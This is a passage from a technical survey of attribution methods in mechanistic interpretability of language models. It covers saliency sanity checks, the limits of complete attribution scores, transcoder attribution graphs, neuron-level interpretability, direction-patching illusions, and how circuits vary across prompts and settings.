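At a minimum, a score should depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using image classifiers, where a saliency map shows each pixel's score. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second check, they trained models on randomly shuffled labels.

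Plain gradients passed the test because their maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. Those maps looked convincing mainly because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without any model.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. These methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the input's shape remains visible even when the gradient is meaningless. A reader who only looks at the map, or compares only absolute scores, can therefore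 miss a failure.

Later work made the checks less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation also passed when the pictures had two objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text and noted that results depend on how one randomizes the weights. Researchers still use the checks, but with less confidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, treats the check as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. Passing shows only that a score depends on the weights, and even a badly wrong score can depend on them.

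### What complete scores cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can fail to predict how the output responds to local changes. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

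The theorem concerns questions about small changes to the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. Any rule that answers from the scores alone has a worst-case chance of being right for models whose output rises, and another for models whose output falls. These two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is $f(t) = t$, and the second is $3t$ up to $t = 0.5$ and $2 - t$ after that. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the feature must get a score of 1 in both. But increasing the input slightly above 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. With more features, linearity leads to the same result for models that ignore all but one of them.

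The theorem mainly requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes in question, as it usually does, and that the class of possible models include functions that behave in any given way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't. The proof assumes continuous features but extends to discrete ones with more than a few values, and to groups of features, such as the numbers in a token's embedding.

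This describes the worst case, so scores could still be informative for the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small networks for five tabular and three image datasets, and integrated gradients and Shapley values performed about as well as guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients did better on some of the tabular data but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test language models.

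Integrated gradients has both desirable properties, and the theorem limits what anyone can infer from the resulting scores. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no method can have both properties at once.

Complete scores are still useful for dividing up the change in output between the baseline and the input. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes, and for larger ones, one can run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change and detect over 90% of real effects, if the output can't change faster than the input. Specific questions about tokens often take far fewer runs. Deleting each token of a 200-token prompt in turn takes 200, and testing one proposed replacement takes one. Token scores can also help in choosing which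 words to test first, and the theorem doesn't rule this out as long as the conclusion rests on the test.

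## The choice of unit: neurons, learned features and subspaces

A prompt comes divided into tokens, but the inside of a model has no single natural division, so the scores depend on how a researcher divides it. Suppose two neurons each go from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one, and the metric is their sum. Each neuron then scores 1. The same two activations can also be described by their components along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. All of the change lies along $(1, 1)$, so that direction scores 2 and the other scores 0. Both sets of scores are exact, although the first spreads the effect over two units and the second assigns it all to one.

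### Learned features

Neurons are the obvious small unit, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to undo this by rewriting an activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes the use of many features at once.

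The resulting features are often easier to interpret than neurons but harder to connect to each other. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, each feature tends to be a combination of many neurons, so tracing its effect through an MLP block can involve too many neurons to follow. A transcoder avoids this by using a few active features to predict the block's output from its input. These features replace the neurons.

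Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a version in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $a^{k}$ for the feature activations at layer $k$ and $W^{k \to \ell}$ for the learned matrix that carries them to layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

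For an 18-layer research model, they trained up to 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. They then replaced the MLP outputs with the features' predictions of those outputs. The resulting "replacement model" had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

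### Attribution graphs

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model match the original exactly. They add the difference between each actual MLP output and its prediction as an error term, and hold the attention weights and normalization scales at their values from the original run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

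$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the direct routes between them. If two features with activations of 2 and 3 have weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term adds 0.1, the input to $t$ is $1 - 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5$. These contributions are shares of the feature's input, and they involve no linearization error because everything between the two features is linear once the attention weights and scales are fixed.

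An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. To rank features by their influence on the answer, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each feature so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. If a token supplies 30% of the answer's input directly, and half the input of a feature that supplies the other 70%, its influence is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

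The graph also depends on the kind of transcoder. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the input tokens with cross-layer features, but only 37% with a separate transcoder for each layer, although both dictionaries had 10 million features. The rest of the influence came from error terms.

Cross-layer features also shorten paths. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph with separate transcoders contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides the reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features that was visible in the longer one. If those features also reinforce each other in the original model, the shorter graph gets the mechanism wrong.

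### What the graphs leave out

Fixing the attention weights means the graph can't show why a head attended to a particular token. One of the paper's prompts mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows features for the earlier "Sally" promoting "Sally" as the answer, but not that the model attended to that token because the word before it was "Aunt". When the same model correctly picks 1945 as the end of World War II from a list of options, the graph traces the answer "B" to the text of option B, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Like RelP, such a graph would miss much of what the S-inhibition heads do.

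A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, adds scores for the attention patterns themselves and calculates how much each head contributes to an edge. The article describes this as a major improvement but still lists many open questions about attention.

Error terms can also hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model an obfuscated request for malware, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

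Inactive features don't appear in the graph, although their absence can matter. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To find such features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Activation patching needs the same kind of contrast between prompts.

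### Checking a graph in the original model

Because the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. They usually multiply the activations of a group of related features by −1 and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9+9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the last digit came from 6+6. These results support separate pathways, but not the more exact claim that suppressing one digit's features makes the model add the other digit to itself.

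Across many pairs of features, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the later feature of ablating the earlier one. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and in its prompt-specific replacement. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

The tests of individual mechanisms are more lenient than this comparison. The researchers typically changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so these tests can't detect the effects through attention that the graph misses.

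Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe. Using features in practice remains laborious. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which only concern syntax or wording, according to a June 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread. Anthropic therefore compared contrasting prompts to narrow the list for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card. Two features can also both be active on a prompt when only one affects the answer, according to a May 2026 post in the same thread, so activity alone does not show that a feature is a cause. Giving a language model a list of each feature's downstream connections modestly improved its ability to predict which features would change the output.

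An investigation of Opus 4.6 checked an internal explanation against outside evidence, using text descriptions of activations instead of an attribution graph. An early version of the model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The Transformer Circuits Thread reports that this led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They also checked their case studies with prompt variations and other interpretability methods. The training examples are especially useful evidence because they exist whatever unit one uses to analyse the model, though finding them doesn't show how much they contributed to the Russian reply.

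### The renewed case for neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata attributes much of the early evidence for superposition to weak tools and to flaws in the architecture of InceptionV1, an older image model. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

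Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Many responses that look unrelated developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". The estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

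A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons on each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups of neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, because random text rarely touches on a neuron's subject. More impressively, in the range where the neurons fire strongly, activations simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neurons.

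A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone inspecting the largest model would therefore have more neurons to examine, even though they make up a smaller share of the total.

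*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. It reads these outputs with the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes "John" for two inputs with little in common, the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention "John".

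In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, since many usually had to be changed before the model got a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts. Ablating one neuron at a time could therefore give a small score to every neuron behind a fact, even if each one is easy to interpret.

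Neurons have a practical advantage for attribution because they are parts of the original model. They need no extra training and leave no error terms, so patching one tests the model itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. Learned features may still be the better unit when no single neuron matches the concept of interest.

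### A direction that works only when patched

A third option is to search for the unit that matters, by looking through all possible directions in an activation instead of a fixed list of neurons or features. Patching a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. If $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the one from the other prompt and $d$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

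$$h + d\,\big(d \cdot (h' - h)\big)$$

Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a patch can succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The simplest case needs only two coordinates. The first changes with the prompt, but nothing downstream reads it. The second stays at zero on both prompts, but the output equals its value. If the activation is $(0, 0)$ on one prompt and $(1, 0)$ on the other, patching gives:

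| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Part along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Part along the diagonal (0.71, −0.71) | (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 |

The two prompts differ along the diagonal because their first coordinates differ. But moving along the diagonal also changes the second coordinate, which is normally dormant, and this affects the output. Replacing the whole activation instead leaves the second coordinate at zero. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the model appears to store the information along the diagonal.

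They found a similar case on the IOI task, in an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They patched between prompts in which the repeated name came first or second. Replacing all of the block's neuron activations raised the logit difference by about 0.4, while replacing only one trained direction lowered it by about 1.3. Roughly half of this direction couldn't affect later layers by itself, yet removing that half cut the effect to less than a third. A search in an MLP block with random weights found a direction with an even larger effect, so the result is weak evidence of what the original block had learned.

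Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides can agree that the patch changes the output. The disagreement matters most when someone uses the patch as evidence of how the model processes ordinary prompts, since a direction can be useful for controlling the output without being part of that process.

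### How training inflates the effect of a direction

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask more generally how part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. This happens often with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces the other prompt's answer. On the benchmark CausalGym, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. A higher CausalGym score supposedly means that a method has found the relevant information more precisely.

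Let $\Delta = h' - h$ be the change in the activation, and $w$ the gradient of the metric halfway between the two activations. To first order, patching along $d$ changes the metric by

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. The effect of one direction can therefore exceed $w \cdot \Delta$ only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

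Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the only direction in which the activation changes. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction scores higher than $(1, 0)$ but isolates the change less cleanly, because patching along it also moves the second coordinate, which is the same on both prompts. With $w = (0, 1)$, the example becomes the illusion in the table above.

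An objective that always rewards a larger effect will push the direction toward this midpoint. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, the largest possible effect, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle, averaged over prompts, at the last residual-stream state before the output. Its median on tasks with two possible answers was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect 3.3 times as large as that of the whole state. Before training any direction, they used the angle to predict the largest effect they could find. For a typical task, the prediction was within about 2% to 6% of that effect, depending on the model.

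This last state is useful for the test because everything that affects the answer passes through it, so replacing all of it has exactly the same effect as switching to the other prompt. The researchers trained DAS there on 1,168 combinations of task and model, using 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the other prompt's answer, DAS exceeded the effect of switching prompts in 1,103 combinations. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to penalize any departure from the effect of switching prompts, DAS typically came within 3% of that effect.

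The second result shows that the objective caused the excess, but a direction can have the right effect and still be wrong, because training optimized for that effect and many directions can produce it. In the example with $w = (1, 1)$, patching along $w$ also gives exactly 1, although the activation changes along $\Delta$. Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this either, because the excess usually persists when those prompts resemble the training set.

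Earlier in the network, DAS is compared with patching the whole activation at the same layer and position. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching prompts.

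Patching a DAS direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and attention explains much of the excess. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the verb of a film review at layer 10. Patching the whole activation produced 9% of the effect of switching prompts, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%. For half of the prompt pairs, patching the direction made a later head attend much more to the verb, and holding the attention weights fixed removed nearly all of the excess. Across all locations, fixing these weights removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the effect of patching whole activations.

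Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned part. The comparison shows when a score depends on a dormant route that the two prompts wouldn't activate on their own, though it doesn't settle whether such a route should count as part of the model's mechanism. Benchmarks that count only how often the answer flips can miss an excessive effect, since a patch that barely flips the answer counts the same as one that overshoots threefold.

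## Averaging scores over prompts

Most of the formulas so far give a component one score for one prompt pair. A published ranking usually combines scores from hundreds or thousands of pairs. To produce one, researchers score every component on each pair, add up its scores across token positions, average over the pairs and keep the components above a cut-off. Each step can change which components are kept.

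### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose a head always promotes whichever name comes first. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it supports the right answer and scores +1. On "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it supports the wrong answer and scores −1. The table compares this head with two others.

| Head | First prompt | Second prompt | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values |
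|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes the first name | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a small, steady effect | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Has no effect, but the estimates are wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The signed mean hides the first head, even though that head matters most on both prompts. Using this average assumes that opposite effects should offset each other, which makes sense for measuring whether a component helps on the task overall.

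The mean of absolute values keeps the first head, but it assumes that every score reflects an actual effect. Estimation errors can no longer cancel, so the third head outranks the second, and adding prompts doesn't correct this. This average also doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts.

Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the size of its signed mean, but use the mean of absolute values for their estimates. Their reason is that cancellation between prompts, combined with imprecise estimates, could hide important components. They measure it with a cancellation ratio, where $s_i$ is the effect on prompt pair $i$:

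$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i s_i\right|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The ratio is 1 for the head that promotes the first name and 0 for the steady head. Effects of 3 and −1 give a ratio of $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. In Pythia models on IOI, they found that effects often cancel across prompts.

Methods average scores differently. Syed and colleagues averaged absolute scores in edge attribution patching, whereas EAP-IG normally averages signed scores and then ranks edges by the absolute value of the average. Some of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from the averaging.

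Another option is to count how often a component recurs. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of components on each prompt and kept those that appeared in at least half of these lists. With EAP-IG scores, the shared components made up a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's list when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. An average over prompts may therefore describe the heads used on a typical prompt quite well but give little information about the neurons.

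### Token positions and the cut-off

Kramár and colleagues score a component separately at each token position. Automatic methods for finding circuits commonly add up an edge's scores across positions, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) identifies as a source of two errors. An edge that scores 1 at one position and −1 at another totals 0. An edge that scores 0.1 at each of 15 positions totals 1.5, so it outranks an edge that scores 1 at a single position.

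The first error, cancellation between positions, seems modest overall. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recomputed EAP-IG scores position by position in five models and found that cancellation removed 7% to 13% of the total absolute score. That figure covers all edges together, so a single edge can still lose its whole score.

The cut-off then determines which edges are in the circuit. A common rule, described in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), is to take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Any cut-off exaggerates small differences near it. If it falls between the 20th edge, which averages 0.101, and the 21st, which averages 0.099, a slightly different sample can swap them, so two samples can give almost the same scores but different circuits.

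### How much circuits vary between samples

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so it should come with a measure of its uncertainty. They first measured how much the effect of a single edge varies between prompts in GPT-2 small, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. An edge that scores 1.5 on one prompt and 0.5 on another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its coefficient of variation is $0.5/1 = 0.5$.

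The coefficient was about 0.5 for exact effects but often above 1 for estimates from edge attribution patching. The estimates had a smaller mean and a smaller spread than the exact effects, but the mean shrank more. Much of the variation in gradient scores therefore comes from the estimation and would not appear with exact patching.

Next, they tested how much whole circuits vary, using EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One test was the bootstrap, which draws $n$ prompts at random from a dataset of $n$ prompts, allowing repeats, and finds a circuit from that sample. Repeating this many times shows how much the circuit depends on which prompts are in the dataset. For average scores alone, a bootstrap needs no further runs of the model, since one can store the score for each prompt and average different selections.

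The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have an index of $14/26 = 0.54$. The last column of the table leaves out subject–verb agreement because the researchers did not paraphrase those prompts.

| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean without subject–verb agreement |
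|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

The bootstrap gives the lowest overlap, which is odd because it is meant to imitate drawing new prompts, so the first two rows should be similar. They probably differ because the underlying prompts did, since Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset and a program that generates prompts. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new prompts and 16% for those from paraphrases. The figure of 0.561 may therefore partly reflect a dataset on which the method worked badly.

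Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the bootstrap overlap with every circuit, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a stable one. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reached it, scoring 1.00 with a circuit of just one edge. The next best scored 0.69. A fixed threshold is hard to justify when the overlap depends so much on circuit size.

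### A change of settings

The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from several versions of the method on the same data, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the task of completing a range of years. One version summed the scores over prompts and replaced activations with their means, which gave 28 edges. Another took the median score and replaced activations with those from the corrupted prompt, which gave 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of $3/35 = 0.086$.

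Part of this is due to size, since the index could not have exceeded $10/28 = 0.36$ even if the larger circuit had contained all ten edges. A third version, which used summed scores with corrupted activations, helps to separate the two changes. It gave 16 edges, and the reported overlap of 0.571 equals $16/28$, so all 16 were among the 28. Changing the replacement value only made the list longer or shorter, so most of the disagreement must come from switching between the sum and the median.

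A median ignores any edge that matters on fewer than half of the prompts. An edge with scores of 3, 0 and 0 has a mean of 1 but a median of 0. Faithfulness would not have revealed the problem here, because the 28-edge and 10-edge circuits gave different answers from the full model on nearly the same share of prompts (19% and 20%).

Some edges appear in most circuits even when the settings change. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of the 330 resulting circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Counting how often each edge appears is more informative than reporting a single circuit, because it separates the edges that nearly every analysis finds from those that depend on the settings.

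### Templates that use different circuits

Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, which are sentences with gaps for names or nouns. Wu and colleagues used their conductance method to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

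For example, the circuits for the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges, with a Jaccard index of 0.13. Wu and colleagues measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the second prompt, this difference was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the first prompt's circuit, it was −0.22, so the wrong form was more likely than the right one.

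These two prompts differ in the problem the model has to solve as well as in wording. In the first, the word that determines the verb is near the beginning, so the model has to carry that word's grammatical number forward to the end. In the second, that word comes last, so no head needs to move the information. This difference could explain the separate circuits.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) also found that circuits depend on the template. It used a different method, which traces the earlier outputs that cause each head to attend where it does, without patching or a corrupted prompt. On IOI, the circuits for single prompts formed clear clusters. In GPT-2, the clusters depended mainly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M on smaller changes in wording. When the task was translated into other languages, the models reused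 components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

### Why the paraphrase results differ

Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues for the finding that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits. Yet paraphrasing gave the highest average overlap of the three tests in that study, 0.799. The results are compatible because the studies compared different things.

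Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before finding each circuit. If a dataset contains several templates, each circuit is a mixture, and two mixtures can look alike even if the prompts in them use different edges. Wu and colleagues compared single prompts, so averaging could not hide the differences. Their clearest result also comes from subject–verb agreement, the task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. The circuits in Wu and colleagues' study had hundreds or thousands of edges, while most of those in Méloux and colleagues' study had a few dozen at most. Many templates may share the few strongest edges even when they don't share the rest.

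How much the prompt is reworded also matters. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied prompts that ask a model to rate or classify text. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as using a different half of the data. In one case, the circuits for the original and reworded prompts overlapped by 74.9%, compared with 65% to 70% for circuits from two halves of the same dataset. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.

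Components also tend to be more stable than the edges between them. In the same study, at least 45% of components still overlapped in every case. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that on average 73% of the heads whose outputs reflect a given task were the same under two styles of prompting. A model can therefore use many of the same heads for two templates but connect them differently.

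Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their evidence that circuits for different templates have almost no overlap covers fewer cases than this conclusion does. On two Python coding tasks, circuits for different templates in an ordinary small transformer had average Jaccard indices of 0.37 and 0.39. These circuits contained about 5% of all edges, so choosing edges at random would have given less than 0.03. Templates clearly affect circuits, but how much depends on the task.

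### Overlap and function

A low Jaccard index does not always mean that two circuits work differently. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, difficulty or kind of words, and tested whether a circuit from one variant remained faithful on another. Of the 136 pairs counted across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither.

The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways. Circuits can therefore differ in almost half of their combined edges and still transfer both ways, so an overlap of 0.561 between bootstrap samples is weak evidence of different mechanisms.

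High overlap between circuits from different prompts is also weak evidence that a circuit is specific to the task. Li and Subramani found an average overlap index of 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks, using heads and MLP blocks as components. Some components that recur on every prompt may be ones the model needs for any task.

### What more prompts can fix

A small sample is the easiest cause of variation to fix. The relative uncertainty of an average over $n$ prompts is the coefficient of variation divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With a coefficient of 0.5, 100 prompts give an uncertainty of 5%, and reaching the same precision with a coefficient of 1 takes 400. Even then, edges with nearly equal scores may still swap places around the cut-off.

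Averaging signed scores over more prompts cancels errors that are too high on some prompts and too low on others, but it doesn't remove errors that always go in the same direction. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, attribution patching gave 0.015 when the true effect was 0.498. If every prompt saturates the weight in this way, the average over a million prompts will still be 0.015. A better estimation method can reduce this error, and exact patching of some components on the same prompts can measure it.

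The third cause is that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts. More data from the same templates makes the average more precise, but it still averages over a mixture of mechanisms. A bootstrap cannot show how the model handles other templates, because it only resamples prompts already in the dataset. Adding new templates makes the sample more representative, but it also adds mechanisms to the mixture.

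Rai and colleagues showed how hard such a mixture can be to detect. They combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and used EAP-IG to find one circuit for both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions, at least as high as that of the circuits found separately for each task. But the separate addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the separate box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the combined circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

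Their remedy is to group prompts with similar attribution scores and find a circuit for each group. The circuits were faithful on different sets of prompts, but Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms. The scores are estimates, so prompts could also end up in different groups because the estimates fail on them in different ways. Exact patching of a few components in each group would help to distinguish differences in mechanism from differences in estimation error.

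## Testing the top-scored components together

Each attribution score rates a single component, but researchers usually want to find a group that carries out a task together. They therefore keep the highest-scoring components as a circuit, ablate everything else on the clean prompt and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They can't predict the result from the individual scores because ablated components interact, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed for the heads outside the IOI circuit.

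### The faithfulness formula

*MIB* defines the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric when only the circuit keeps its clean activations, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric when the ablation covers the whole model. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the full model, −0.5 with everything ablated and 2.7 with the circuit intact, the faithfulness is $(2.7 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5) = 0.8$.

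Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ greatly changes the faithfulness score for some prompt pairs. Suppose the corrupted prompt swaps the two names and every ablated activation comes from that prompt. Ablating the whole model then reproduces the corrupted run, with a logit difference of about −3.5. A circuit that gives both names the same logit can't do the task, yet its faithfulness is $(0 + 3.5)/(3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues, who reported 87% for the IOI heads, divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's without subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ from either. Their formula gives this circuit a score of zero, so figures from the two formulas aren't comparable.

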